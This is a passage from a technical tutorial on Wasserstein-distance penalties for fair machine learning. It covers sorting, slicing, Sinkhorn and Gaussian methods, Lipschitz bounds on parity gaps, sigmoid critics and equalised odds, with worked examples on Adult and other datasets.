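| 0.3 to 0.4 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 0.017 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 0.033 |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0.150 |
| 0.9 to 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 0.233, which is W1. The gap at a single threshold can be much larger than the average, as it is here between 0.6 and 0.9.

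Jiang and colleagues also show that W1 is the share of decisions, averaged over all thresholds between 0 and 1, that would change if the optimal transport plan moved one group's scores onto the other's. Moving a score from 0.3 to 0.4, for example, changes the decision only if the threshold lies between those values, which is true of one tenth of thresholds.

### Gradients from the whole training set

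Small batches give a poor picture of each group's scores. A random batch of 50 people from Adult contains only about 16 women. In 2019 Risser and colleagues dealt with this by taking the distributions from the whole training set and the gradients from the batch. For each batch, their method goes through these steps:

1. Score everyone in the training set and record each group's cumulative distribution on a grid of J evenly spaced values. For a very large training set, a random sample of perhaps 10 × J people is enough.
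2. For each person i in the batch, find the percentile of the score sᵢ within that person's own group.
3. Look up the other group's score at the same percentile, cᵢ.
4. Approximate the derivative of squared W2 for that person as

$$\frac{2\,\Delta\tau}{|B|}\cdot\frac{s_i-c_i}{N_i}$$

Here |B| is the batch size and Δτ is the step used to integrate over percentiles. Nᵢ is the number of people from the same group in the next interval of the grid. If the 80th percentile score is 0.3 for women and 0.5 for men, the penalty pushes up the score of a woman at that percentile of her group and pushes down the score of a man at that percentile of his.

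The division by Nᵢ comes from a rough estimate of how one person's score shifts the group's percentiles. It weakens the penalty's effect on people in crowded parts of the score range, and it makes the formula undefined if the next interval is empty. The exact derivative avoids both problems because it gives every member of a group equal weight. Rodríguez-Vítores and colleagues offer it as a simpler alternative, but their batches contained about a fifth of each group, so they had less need for distributions from the full training set.

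Risser and colleagues estimate that computing the distributions takes order n operations, plus about log₂ J steps to place each person on the grid. They don't count rescoring all n people for every batch, which would take most of the computing time for a large network.

They also proposed choosing λ by first training the network for several passes through the data with λ = 0, then setting λ to between 0.1 and 1 times the ratio of the task loss's average gradient to the penalty's. On Adult, they adjusted this multiplier after each pass, cutting it by 10% if accuracy was below 75%. Otherwise, they raised it by 10% if the disparate impact ratio was below 0.85.

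The same steps can target error rates. Computing the penalty only on people whose true outcome is positive brings the groups' true positive rates together. Another variant compares the groups' squared errors, (s − y)², where y is the true outcome, 0 or 1. This evens out the size of the errors, but not whether the scores are too high or too low. A low earner with a score of 0.8 and a high earner with a score of 0.2 both have a squared error of 0.64. The penalty could therefore be zero even if all the errors among men were false positives and all those among women were false negatives.

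### Logistic regression with a W1 penalty

Jiang and colleagues used W1 to train logistic regressions for several groups at once. Instead of comparing every pair of groups, they moved each group's scores towards a shared target, the barycentre. This is the distribution with the smallest average W1 distance from the groups, weighted by their size. In the notation used here, the loss is

$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\sum_{a}W_1(\mu_a,\bar\mu)$$

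where μₐ is the distribution of group a's scores and μ̄ is the barycentre. They started from an ordinary logistic regression, computed the barycentre of its scores once, and kept it fixed. At each step they matched every group's sorted scores with sorted values from the barycentre, then moved the scores towards their matches. The cost is of order N log N for N people, and a step took about 0.02 seconds.

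The table gives their results on Adult for four groups: Black women, Black men, white women and white men. The last column is the sum of the average parity gaps, and therefore of the W1 distances, for all six pairs of groups.

| | Wrong decisions at threshold 0.5 | Total W1 between groups |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 14.2% | 0.806 |
| W1 penalty | 19.9% | 0.044 |
| W1 penalty, race and sex not among the inputs | 23.0% | 0.023 |
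| Scores adjusted after training | 17.4% | 0.042 |

The adjustment in the last row replaces each score with the barycentre's score at the same percentile. It treated the groups about as evenly as the penalty did and made fewer errors at a threshold of 0.5, but it requires knowing each person's group when the decision is made. Averaged over all thresholds, the error rates were similar, at 21.4% for the adjustment and 20.8% for the penalty.

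The error rate of 23.0% is barely better than the rate of about 24% that would come from predicting a low income for everyone. The same problem appeared in a second dataset, where the task was to identify the 30% of US communities with the most crime. The penalised model was wrong for 31.3% of communities and had a parity gap of zero at threshold 0.5, which is what labelling none of them high-crime would produce. Jiang and colleagues had chosen the settings with the smallest disparity, and a model that makes the same decision for everyone has no disparity. In 2025 Rodríguez-Vítores and colleagues also found that accuracy fell when they applied squared W2 to scores from simulated data.

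### Why aligned scores protect only one head

Suppose the head computes a linear score s = w·z from the representation z. By the chain rule, the penalty's gradient for person i's representation is

$$\frac{\partial W}{\partial z_i}=\frac{\partial W}{\partial s_i}\,w$$

The penalty can therefore move a representation only along the direction w. Nothing brings the groups together in the other 63 directions.

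Suppose a representation has two numbers. The first has the same distribution for men and women, and the second is 1 for every man and 0 for every woman. A head that uses only the first number has a penalty of zero. Another head that uses only the second scores every man 1 and every woman 0, so W1 between the two groups' scores is 1. Aligning scores is enough if one organisation trains the network and uses it for one task. Risser and colleagues left penalties on hidden layers to future work.

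### Slicing representations

Slicing extends sorting to vectors. It projects the representations onto many random directions and averages the squared distances between the projections:

$$SW_2^2\approx\frac{1}{k}\sum_{l=1}^{k}W_2^2\left(\theta_l\cdot z^A,\;\theta_l\cdot z^B\right)$$

Each θ is a random vector of length 1. The computation has four steps:

1. Draw k random directions.
2. For each direction, multiply every representation by θ to get one number per person.
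3. Sort each group's numbers and compute squared W2 as for scores.
4. Average the k results.

Each direction contributes a gradient along θ, as a linear head contributes one along w. Averaging these gradients moves representations in many directions at once. With k = 50, the projections take about 3.2 million multiplications per batch, and sorting adds little computation.

In the earlier example of a square, with group A at (0, 0) and (1, 1) and group B at the other two corners, the distance between the groups is zero when the points are projected onto either axis. On the diagonal through A's points, A lands at 0 and 1.41 and both of B's points land at 0.71, so squared W2 is 0.5. The average of squared W2 over all directions is about 0.18, compared with 1 in the original two dimensions.

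The sliced distance is never larger than W2, because a projection cannot lengthen the distance between two points. The difference grows with dimension. If one cloud is a shifted copy of the other, the squared sliced distance in d dimensions is W2² divided by d. For 64-dimensional representations, the same λ therefore has 1/64 of the effect it would have with W2².

Rodríguez-Vítores and colleagues trained an autoencoder with this penalty under differential privacy, which limits how much a trained network can reveal about any one person. They added random noise to every gradient, enough to hide the effect of replacing one person's data. To limit that effect, they capped the size of the representations and of their derivatives. They proved that, with these caps, one person's largest possible effect on the penalty's gradient is inversely proportional to the size of the smaller group. This maximum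 was about 0.015 in their experiment, which had about 3,000 people per group in each batch.

The data described 30,000 simulated people with 16 features each. Eight features were noisy copies of two quantities that determined a yes-or-no outcome, and the other eight were noisy copies of the group label. Group and outcome matched for 70% of people. The encoder reduced each person's features to two numbers. Training ran for 500 steps with 50 directions, and the values of λ included 0 and 3.

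As λ rose, the groups' representations moved closer together. The total reconstruction error increased considerably, but the error on the eight outcome features changed little, so the encoder had mostly discarded the copies of the group label. A new logistic regression, trained to predict the outcome from the representations, was less accurate but had a disparate impact ratio closer to 1. The privacy noise made little difference to these results.

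Training a new head is a fairer test than reusing the original one, but this head was linear, and the experiment did not measure leakage. The task was also easy because fifty directions cover a plane thoroughly, though they are sparse in 64 dimensions, and because half of the features carried only the group label. In Adult, by contrast, clues to a person's sex are mixed with information that helps predict income.

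### Sinkhorn iterations

The third method works with the full transport plan. Exact solvers are slow, with a cost that grows at least as n³ log n. Cuturi (2013), in *Sinkhorn Distances*, made the problem easier by rewarding plans that spread their mass out:

$$\min_{P}\;\sum_{i,j}P_{ij}C_{ij}-\varepsilon H(P),\qquad H(P)=-\sum_{i,j}P_{ij}\log P_{ij}$$

C is the table of distances, or squared distances, between members of the two groups. P is the transport plan, H is its entropy, and ε sets how strongly the problem favours spreading. The solution always has the form

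$$P_{ij}=a_i\,e^{-C_{ij}/\varepsilon}\,b_j$$

Finding the plan therefore means finding one multiplier for each row and one for each column. The algorithm starts from the table of values exp(−C/ε), rescales each row and then each column to the correct total, and repeats both steps.

Suppose group A has members at 0 and 1, and group B has members at 0 and 2. The optimal plan leaves 0 where it is and moves 1 to 2, so W1 = 0.5. With ε = 1, the starting table has rows (1, 0.135) and (0.368, 0.368). Each row should add up to 0.5, so the first becomes (0.440, 0.060) and the second (0.25, 0.25). The columns now add up to 0.690 and 0.310, and rescaling each to 0.5 completes the first iteration.

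| | 0 to 0 | 0 to 2 | 1 to 0 | 1 to 2 | Transport cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iteration 1 | 0.319 | 0.096 | 0.181 | 0.404 | 0.777 |
| Iteration 2 | 0.356 | 0.126 | 0.144 | 0.374 | 0.769 |
| Iteration 3 | 0.364 | 0.133 | 0.136 | 0.367 | 0.769 |
| Limit | 0.366 | 0.134 | 0.134 | 0.366 | 0.769 |

The iterations settle quickly, but on a cost about 54% above W1. A smaller ε gives a more accurate answer and takes longer. In this example, the final cost and the share of the remaining error in the row totals that survives each iteration are

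| ε | Transport cost | Error surviving each iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.975 | 0.25% |
| 1 | 0.769 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.619 | 58% |
| 0.2 | 0.507 | 97% |
| 0.1 | 0.500 | 99.98% |

Cuturi tested the method on images of handwritten digits. Even with little smoothing, Sinkhorn distances stayed about 10% above the exact ones. They still gave more accurate classification than exact distances did, most often with ε equal to one ninth of the median distance between pixels. On large problems the method ran more than 100,000 times faster than exact solvers on the same processor.

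Later work confirmed that Sinkhorn iteration needs little computation. *Near-linear time approximation algorithms for optimal transport via Sinkhorn iteration* (2017) proves that the running time for a given accuracy grows almost in proportion to the size of the distance table. *A Review on Modern Computational Optimal Transport Methods* (2020) gives the running time as n² log n times the number of dimensions, where n is the number of people per group. For the batch of 500 people per group, filling the table of 250,000 distances takes about 16 million operations, and 20 iterations add about 10 million more.

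ε is in the same units as the entries of C, so its effect depends on the scale of the representation. If C contains distances and the encoder halves every number, a fixed ε smooths twice as strongly. Setting ε relative to the median distance in each batch avoids this.

### Removing the entropy bias

Smoothing can make the penalty positive even when the two groups are identical. Suppose each group has one member at 0 and one at 1. With ε = 1, the plan still moves 27% of the mass from one position to the other, so the penalty is 0.269 instead of 0. The encoder can lower it by moving all the representations closer together, which destroys information unrelated to the group.

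Feydy, Séjourné and colleagues (2018), in *Interpolating between Optimal Transport and MMD using Sinkhorn Divergences*, showed this shrinkage by fitting one cloud of points to another. They analysed a correction that subtracts each group's cost of transport to itself:

$$S_\varepsilon(A,B)=OT_\varepsilon(A,B)-\tfrac12OT_\varepsilon(A,A)-\tfrac12OT_\varepsilon(B,B)$$

OT is the smoothed cost including an entropy term, which they measure relative to a plan that pairs people at random. They prove that, for the usual distances and any positive ε, the corrected value is zero only when the two distributions are identical. In the example with one group's members at 0 and 1 and the other's at 0 and 2, the corrected value for ε = 1 is 0.880 − 0.190 − 0.283 = 0.407, much closer to the true 0.5 than the uncorrected 0.769.

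The corrected value approaches the exact transport cost as ε approaches zero. As ε grows, it approaches the average distance between the groups minus half the average distance within each, which is 1 − 0.25 − 0.5 = 0.25 in the example. This large-ε limit belongs to a family of measures called maximum mean discrepancies, which take less computation but can give very weak gradients for points at the edge of a cloud.

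The gradient is also simple. If C contains squared distances, the derivative for person i in a group of n people is

$$\frac{2}{n}\left(\bar z_i^{\,\text{own}}-\bar z_i^{\,\text{other}}\right)$$

The first term in brackets is the average position of the person's partners in the transport plan from their group to itself, and the second is the average position of their partners in the other group. When the groups are identical, the two averages cancel and the penalty no longer moves anyone's representation.

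Feydy and colleagues found that 10 or 20 iterations were enough for points in a unit square when ε was at least 0.05, and that three were usually enough for each group's transport to itself. Using the formula at convergence instead of differentiating through every iteration made the calculation two to three times faster. Above about 10,000 people per group, the distance table no longer fits in a graphics processor's memory, so Feydy's team recomputed its entries as needed and handled 100,000 points per group in three dimensions within seconds. *Exploiting MMD and Sinkhorn divergences for fair and transferable representation learning* (Oneto, Donini and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to fair representations.

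### Matching means and covariances

If both groups' representations follow Gaussian distributions, W2 has a closed form that needs neither sorting nor iteration:

$$W_2^2=\lVert m_A-m_B\rVert^2+\operatorname{tr}\left(\Sigma_A+\Sigma_B-2\left(\Sigma_B^{1/2}\Sigma_A\Sigma_B^{1/2}\right)^{1/2}\right)$$

The m's are the group means and the Σ's are the covariance matrices, which record how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. The trace, tr, adds up a matrix's diagonal entries. For single scores with standard deviations σ, the formula reduces to

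$$W_2^2=(m_A-m_B)^2+(\sigma_A-\sigma_B)^2$$

Computing the penalty means estimating the means and covariances from the batch, taking the matrix square roots and adding up the terms. Automatic differentiation supplies the gradient. For single scores, the derivative for a person in group A with score u is

$$\frac{2}{n}\left[(m_A-m_B)+(\sigma_A-\sigma_B)\frac{u-m_A}{\sigma_A}\right]$$

The first term shifts the whole group towards the other group's mean, and the second stretches or squeezes it to match the other group's spread. Computing the covariances takes on the order of nd² operations, roughly 4 million for the example batch, and the square roots take on the order of d³, a few hundred thousand. A covariance matrix for 64 numbers has 2,080 distinct entries, so estimates of it from small batches are poor.

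The formula detects some differences that a linear critic misses. For group A's scores of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 and group B's of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, it gives W2 = 0.245, which matches the result from sorting because B's scores are A's scaled down around the same mean. It also gives the correct distance of 1 for the two groups at opposite corners of a square, because the two coordinates rise together in group A and move in opposite directions in group B.

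For distributions that are not Gaussian, the formula gives a lower bound on W2 that can be zero even when the groups are easy to tell apart. Suppose group A has scores of −1, −1, 1 and 1, and group B has −1.414, 0, 0 and 1.414. Both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the penalty is zero and the encoder gets no gradient from it. Pairing the sorted scores gives W1 = 0.707, and a classifier that checks whether a score is exactly 1 or −1 identifies everyone's group.

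## What a small distance guarantees about predictions

Training with a Wasserstein penalty usually leaves the groups' representations close but not identical. If a head's output changes gradually with the representation, the remaining distance limits how much its predictions can differ between the groups.

### The gap in average scores

Suppose a head h has Lipschitz constant K, so that moving a representation by a distance d changes the score by at most Kd. Dividing its scores by K gives a function that meets the critic's slope limit of 1, and no such function can produce a gap larger than W1. Therefore

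$$\left|\mathbb{E}_A[h]-\mathbb{E}_B[h]\right|\le K\,W_1$$

The main theorem of Feng and colleagues states that two groups' average scores differ by at most K times W1. Here W1 is the Wasserstein distance between the groups' representations, and K is the most the prediction head's score can change per unit of distance. If W1 is 0.05 and K is 2, the average scores differ by at most 0.1. No smaller limit holds for every such head, because if group B is a copy of group A shifted by 0.05, a head that rises by 2 per unit in the direction of the shift produces a gap of exactly 0.1.

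For a logistic head, K is at most a quarter of the length of the weight vector, because the sigmoid function that converts the weighted sum into a score has a maximum slope of 1/4. With 64 weights of 0.5 each, the length is 4 and K is at most 1. For a head with several layers, the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is an upper limit on K, but it can be far above the true value.

Some researchers treat a limited slope as a form of fairness in itself, called individual fairness, because it gives similar people similar scores. "Similar" here means close together in the representation, so a limited slope does not guarantee similar scores for two people with similar records if the encoder places them far apart.

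The bound K on the head's slope also limits the distance between the groups' scores. When the optimal transport plan moves a representation, its score changes by at most K times the distance moved, so W1 between the groups' scores is at most K times W1 between their representations. For scores between 0 and 1, the same limit applies to the parity gap averaged over all thresholds.

Most decisions use a single threshold. If every man scores 0.501 and every woman 0.499, the average scores differ by only 0.002, but with a threshold of 0.5, every man gets the favourable decision and no woman does.

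### The gap at a single threshold

In *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression*, Zhao limits the parity gap at the worst threshold by assuming that neither group's scores are too crowded. Let C be the highest density of scores in either group. For example, C = 2 means that no interval of width 0.01 contains more than 2% of a group. If the head has Lipschitz constant ρ and W1 between the representations is ε, then at every threshold

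$$\text{parity gap}\le 2\sqrt{C\rho\varepsilon}$$

With C = 2, ρ = 1 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 2√0.02, or about 0.28. It therefore allows a parity gap of up to 28 points even when the distance keeps the average scores within 1 point of each other.

The square root comes from the area between the groups' cumulative distribution curves, which equals W1 between their scores. Suppose the curves are a height g apart at some threshold. Neither curve can rise faster than C, so the gap can close only at a distance of at least g/C on each side of the threshold. The area therefore contains a triangle with height g and base 2g/C, whose area is g²/C. Since the whole area is at most ρε, g is at most √(Cρε).

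This argument gives half of Zhao's limit, or 0.14 in the example. A gap of that size can occur if 14.1% of the men have scores spread evenly over an interval of width 0.071 just above the threshold, 14.1% of the women have scores spread evenly over an equal interval just below it, and the remaining men and women have the same distribution of scores. W1 is then 0.141 × 0.071 = 0.01, and the parity gap is 14.1 points.

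The table gives the limits for C = 2 and ρ = 1, in percentage points.

| W1 between representations | Gap in average scores | Zhao's limit at any threshold | Largest gap that can occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 89 | 45 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 28 | 14 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 8.9 | 4.5 |
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 2.8 | 1.4 |

Guaranteeing a gap one tenth as large requires a distance one hundredth as large. The bound also fails if many people have exactly the same score, because C is then infinite. However, the triangle argument uses only the density of scores near the threshold. For a threshold of 0.5, having many scores near 0.5 weakens the guarantee, because a slight shift there reverses many decisions, but having many scores near 0.02 does not.

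### The gap in average error

Zhao also limits the difference between the groups' average absolute errors. A person with score h(z) and true outcome y has an error of |h(z) − y|. Changing both the representation and the outcome changes this error by at most ρ times the change in z plus the change in y. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, that sum is at most √(ρ² + 1) times the straight-line distance between the two combined points (z, y). Therefore

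$$\left|\text{error}_A-\text{error}_B\right|\le\sqrt{\rho^2+1}\;W_1\left((z,y)_A,\,(z,y)_B\right)$$

The distance in this bound is between joint distributions of representations and outcomes, so a penalty on the representations alone cannot reduce it to zero if the groups' outcomes differ. If 40% of men and 20% of women are high earners, and the encoder gives everyone the same representation, the joint distance is still 0.2. A head that scores everyone 0 has ρ = 0 and average errors of 0.4 for men and 0.2 for women. The difference of 0.2 is the largest the bound allows.

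### Close together but easy to tell apart

All these guarantees depend on the head's slope. Suppose a representation is a single number, with 500 men at 0, 0.002, ..., 0.998 and 500 women at 0.001, 0.003, ..., 0.999. Moving each man up by 0.001 turns the men's distribution into the women's, so W1 is 0.001. But multiplying the number by 1,000 and checking whether the result is even identifies the group without error. With any other spacing ε between neighbouring points, W1 is ε and the group can still be identified without error.

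If a head's score rises steadily with the representation, the numbers of men and women above any threshold differ by at most one, so the parity gap is at most 0.2 percentage points. A head whose score zigzags between 1 and 0 from each point to the next gives every man a score of 1 and every woman a score of 0. Its slope is 1,000, so K times W1 is 1, and the bound allows the largest possible gap in average scores.

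Only a distance of exactly zero prevents every classifier from predicting the group better than by guessing. Feng and colleagues overstated this guarantee when they wrote that reducing the distance automatically provides it.

A guarantee for every head requires a measure that does not depend on how far apart people's representations are. *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation* (Gupta, Ferber and colleagues, 2021) proves that the parity gap of any decision rule is at most the total variation between the groups' representations. It also proves that limiting mutual information, which measures how much the representation reveals about the group, limits total variation. In the example of alternating points, total variation is 1, the maximum.

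The encoder of Gupta and colleagues adds random noise to each representation. Noise can also turn a small W1 into a guarantee for every head, because it makes nearby people hard to tell apart. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ in every direction, the total variation between the noisy versions of two points a distance d apart is at most d/(σ√(2π)). Averaging over the transport plan gives

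$$\text{total variation}\le\frac{W_1}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\approx 0.4\,\frac{W_1}{\sigma}$$

With σ = 0.01, the alternating points have a total variation of at most 0.04, so no head can have a parity gap above 4 percentage points, and leakage cannot exceed 52%. The noise also blurs any useful detail finer than about 0.01. The guarantee fails if someone can average many noisy copies of the same person's representation.

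### Shrinking the representation

If an encoder divides every number in every representation by 100, W1 falls by a factor of 100 but no information about the group disappears. The bound on average scores doesn't improve either, because a head with weights 100 times as large gives everyone the same score as before. Its Lipschitz constant K is also 100 times as large, so K times W1 is unchanged.

In 2021 Gupta and colleagues found a related problem in two methods that trained encoders against classifier adversaries. On the Adult dataset, a new classifier could not predict gender from the representations. But after they subtracted each feature's mean and divided by its standard deviation, a classifier with the same architecture as the original adversary predicted gender easily. Adding batch normalisation, a similar kind of scaling, to the adversary during training made little difference. Leakage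 also stayed high in Leteno and colleagues' later experiments on tweets.

Limiting the head's slope during training discourages the encoder from shrinking the representations. Feng and colleagues suggest clipping the head's weights or using weight decay, which penalises large weights. Zhao clipped the weights of both the critic and the head. If the slope is at most 1 and the representations span a range of only 0.01, scores can differ by at most 0.01. The head then cannot separate high earners from others, so the task loss stays high until the encoder spreads the representations out. Limiting the decoder's slope has the same effect in an autoencoder.

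The limit applies only to the head used in training. Anyone who later receives the representations can train a steeper head. To get a guarantee for a new head, an organisation has to calculate or restrict that head's Lipschitz constant and multiply it by the distance.

Another remedy is to fix the scale before computing the penalty, for example by dividing each number by its standard deviation across both groups. This cancels a uniform shrinkage, but the penalty can still miss small differences between numbers. Suppose each person's representation has two numbers that vary widely from person to person. The second number is 0.001 higher than the first for every man and 0.001 lower for every woman. If the first number has the same distribution in both groups, W1 is at most 0.002, but subtracting one number from the other identifies everyone's group. Adding noise of a fixed size would hide this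 difference. It would also discourage shrinking, because the noise would obscure a representation that was too small.

### A single sigmoid as the critic

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Learning fair representation with a parametric integral probability metric*, replaced the Wasserstein critic with a single sigmoid unit. Their measure is

$$d=\max_{\theta,\,b}\left|\mathbb{E}_A[\sigma(\theta\cdot z+b)]-\mathbb{E}_B[\sigma(\theta\cdot z+b)]\right|$$

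where σ is the sigmoid function, θ is a list of weights and b is a constant. The outputs always lie between 0 and 1, so the gap has a maximum even though the weights have no limit. For a representation of 60 numbers, the critic has only 61 parameters.

With very large weights, the sigmoid becomes a yes-or-no test of which side of a flat boundary a person is on. The parity gap of any linear head, at any threshold, is therefore at most d. Kim and colleagues prove a version of this result with an unspecified constant. The result doesn't require a limit on the head's slope or an assumption about how crowded the scores are. If d is 0.01, the parity gap of a linear head is at most 1 point, whereas Zhao's bound allows 28 points for a W1 of 0.01 in the earlier example.

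The sigmoid critic also detects differences that a linear critic misses. In the earlier example, group A has scores of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and group B has scores of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. One third of A and none of B scores above 0.7, so d is 1/3. When each group occupies two opposite corners of a square, d is 1/2. Kim and colleagues prove that d is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

Shrinking the representation does not change d, because the best critic's weights can grow to compensate. In practice, a critic with small weights and little training may not adjust fast enough as the encoder changes. Like W1, d can be small even when the group is perfectly recoverable, as on the alternating points, where d is only 0.002.

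For nonlinear heads, the guarantee is weaker. Kim and colleagues consider heads that a network with one hidden layer of sigmoid units can approximate closely. They prove that

$$\left|\mathbb{E}_A[h]-\mathbb{E}_B[h]\right|\le c\,d^{1/3}$$

for some constant c. The exponent comes from balancing two errors:

1. A network with n sigmoid units can approximate the head with an error of at most a constant divided by √n.
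2. Each unit contributes at most its output weight times d to the gap in average scores. If no output weight exceeds B, the units together contribute at most nBd.
3. More units reduce the approximation error but increase the other term. Choosing n close to d^(−2/3) makes both proportional to d^(1/3).

If d is 0.001, for example, n is 100 and d^(1/3) is 0.1. Halving the limit on the gap requires d to be eight times smaller. Kim and colleagues note that 1/3 may not be the best possible exponent. If the absolute output weights add up to at most V however many units the network has, the units together contribute at most Vd to the gap. Adding units can then make the approximation error as small as desired, so the limit becomes proportional to d.

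They also prove a limit proportional to d for very smooth heads, including support vector machines with a Gaussian kernel, a common type of nonlinear classifier. But the constant in their proof includes a factor of 2 for every number in the representation. With 60 numbers, these factors alone multiply to more than 10¹⁸, so the theorem shows how fast the gap must shrink as d shrinks but gives no useful limit on its size. Both theorems for nonlinear heads concern average scores and averages of powers of the scores, not decisions made by applying a threshold to them.

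### Sigmoid critics compared with larger adversaries

Kim and colleagues tested the method in 2022 on three main datasets. In Adult, the protected attribute is gender. COMPAS contains criminal records of more than 5,000 people in Florida, with race as the protected attribute and reoffending within two years as the outcome. Health contains the patient records that Madras and colleagues used, again with age over 70 as the protected attribute.

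The encoder had one layer and produced 60 numbers for Adult, 8 for COMPAS and 40 for Health. In the main test, the researchers trained an autoencoder without outcome labels for 300 passes through the data. They updated the critic twice for each encoder update. They then froze the encoder and trained five kinds of head: a linear model, a support vector machine and three small neural networks. They compared this method with that of Madras and colleagues, which uses a neural network as its adversary, and averaged five runs of each.

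On COMPAS, the sigmoid critic gave a better combination of accuracy and parity for all five heads. The next table covers five more Health tasks, labeled with codes for groups of medical conditions, and two more datasets. ACSIncome is a census dataset that Ding and colleagues built to replace Adult, and Toxicity consists of online comments. Each cell gives accuracy followed by the parity gap in percentage points.

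| Task | No penalty | Neural network adversary | Sigmoid critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSC2A3 | 66.5%, 11.0 | 64.2%, 10.3 | 64.6%, 5.5 |
| METAB3 | 66.9%, 9.3 | 66.2%, 9.1 | 66.4%, 8.4 |
| ARTHSPIN | 69.5%, 6.2 | 69.0%, 4.7 | 69.2%, 3.6 |
| NEUMENT | 75.9%, 30.2 | 73.0%, 17.0 | 72.8%, 13.8 |
| RESPR4 | 73.0%, 1.1 | 72.7%, 0.9 | 72.7%, 0.3 |
| ACSIncome | 71.6%, 13.5 | 69.4%, 2.7 | 69.5%, 1.7 |
| Toxicity | 80.2%, 4.2 | 79.0%, 2.1 | 79.0%, 1.3 |

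The sigmoid critic had a smaller gap than the larger adversary on all seven tasks, at nearly the same accuracy. The difference in gap ranged from 0.6 points on RESPR4 to 4.8 on MSC2A3. The larger adversary took 17% to 21% longer to train. On Adult, the larger adversary's results varied considerably with the learning rate under one common optimiser and often got worse at particular values of λ, while the sigmoid critic's results changed smoothly.

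The two methods differ in training loss as well as critic size, so the comparison does not show that the smaller critic caused the improvement. Kim and colleagues also judged the representations by the parity gaps of new heads, not by leakage. Later results from Leteno and colleagues show why parity gaps and leakage need separate tests.

### Aligning people with the same outcome

Whereas aligning whole groups serves demographic parity, a penalty for equalised odds has to compare people with the same true outcome:

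$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\left[W(\mu_A^1,\mu_B^1)+W(\mu_A^0,\mu_B^0)\right]$$

The superscript 1 marks people with a positive outcome and 0 marks everyone else. Kim and colleagues note that their theorems also hold when these smaller groups replace the full groups. The Lipschitz bound holds too, so the average scores of male and female high earners differ by at most K times the W1 distance between their representations.

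The two kinds of alignment can conflict. Suppose 40 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women are high earners. Each person's representation is either 0 or 1, and the head predicts a high income for everyone whose representation is 1.

| Alignment | Men at 1 | Women at 1 | W1, everyone | W1, high earners | W1, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within outcomes | 40 high earners | 20 high earners | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
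| Whole groups | 30 high earners | 20 high earners, 10 others | 0 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

Aligning the groups within each outcome gives perfect predictions and satisfies equalised odds, but leaves a 20-point parity gap. Aligning the groups as a whole removes that gap by placing 10 high-earning men at 0 and 10 lower-earning women at 1. The true positive rate is then 75% for men and 100% for women, and the false positive rate is 0% for men and 12.5% for women.

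All three distances can be zero only if high earners and others also have the same distribution of representations. If they are all zero, the men's distribution is 0.4μ¹ + 0.6μ⁰ and the women's is 0.2μ¹ + 0.8μ⁰, and these are equal only when μ¹ = μ⁰. The representation is then useless for predicting income.

Alignment within outcomes also needs outcome labels during training, so it doesn't work for an autoencoder trained without them. It divides the data into smaller groups as well. Women with high incomes make up about 3.5% of the Adult dataset, so a random batch of 512 people contains about 18 of them.

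### The Wasserstein dependency measure

A different approach is to measure how strongly the prediction depends on the group. The Wasserstein dependency measure, which Leteno and colleagues use for text classification, does this for any two variables U and V:

$$I_W(U,V)=W_1\left(p(U,V),\;p(U)\,p(V)\right)$$

The first distribution describes the pairs of values that occur together. The second, the product of the marginals, describes the pairs that would occur if someone randomly shuffled the values of V among people. If U and V are independent, shuffling does not change the distribution of pairs, so the measure is zero. The definition works for any number of groups and for continuous attributes such as age.

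Leteno and colleagues prove a lemma that ties the measure to parity gaps. They code each decision and each group as a vector with a 1 in one position and 0 elsewhere. If the distance between two vectors is the sum of the absolute differences between their entries, then

$$I_W(\hat Y,A)=\sum_a P(A=a)\sum_y\left|P(\hat Y=y\mid A=a)-P(\hat Y=y)\right|$$

where Ŷ is the decision and A is the group. With ordinary straight-line distances, the right-hand side is multiplied by √2/2, or about 0.71.

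In the earlier example of 100 men and 100 women, the network predicts a high income for 38% of men and 16% of women. The overall rate is 27%, so each group's rates of high and low predictions differ from the overall rates by 11 points each, for a total of 0.22. The sum is ½ × 0.22 + ½ × 0.22 = 0.22, which equals the parity gap.

For two groups of unequal size, the measure is 4q(1 − q) times the parity gap, where q is one group's share of the population. On Adult, which is 67.5% men, the factor is 0.88. For a group that makes up 1% of the population, the factor is 0.04, so a parity gap of 50 points gives a measure of 0.02. A penalty based on this measure therefore does little to make the encoder treat a small minority equally.

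The lemma has a counterpart for people with the same true outcome, in which the measure relates the correctness of each decision to the person's group. In the same example, the true positive rates are 80% for the 40 male high earners and 60% for the 20 female high earners. With the same distances as before, the measure is 0.18, slightly below the 20-point gap because the groups differ in size.

These equalities apply to final decisions, which change in jumps and so provide no gradient for training. Leteno and colleagues therefore apply the penalty to the internal vectors of their task and group networks. They prove that this also limits the dependency between the two networks' decisions. The limit is looser if the final layers are steep or if many people's top two scores are close, because a small change in the vectors can then change the decision.

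For example, suppose there are two outcomes and two equally large groups, the final layers have a Lipschitz constant of 1, and both networks' top scores are at least 1 ahead of the runner-up for 95% of people. With straight-line distances, a dependency of 0.01 between the internal vectors then limits the dependency between the decisions to 0.24, and so limits the parity gap between the predicted groups to 34 percentage points.

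Errors in predicting the group also weaken the guarantee, raising the limit by 2√2 times the error rate. On the tweets, the group network was 88.5% accurate, which adds 0.33 to the limit. For two equally large groups, this increase alone corresponds to a parity gap of 46 percentage points.

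## The least accuracy that equal treatment of groups must cost

If two groups' true outcomes differ, making their predictions alike forces some to be wrong. Researchers have proved lower limits on these errors that hold for every encoder, head and training method.

### Classification and base rates

Suppose 30% of men and 10% of women are high earners. These shares are the groups' base rates. If a network satisfies demographic parity by predicting high incomes for 20% of each group, it must miss at least 10 high earners in every 100 men and wrongly label at least 10 in every 100 women as high earners.

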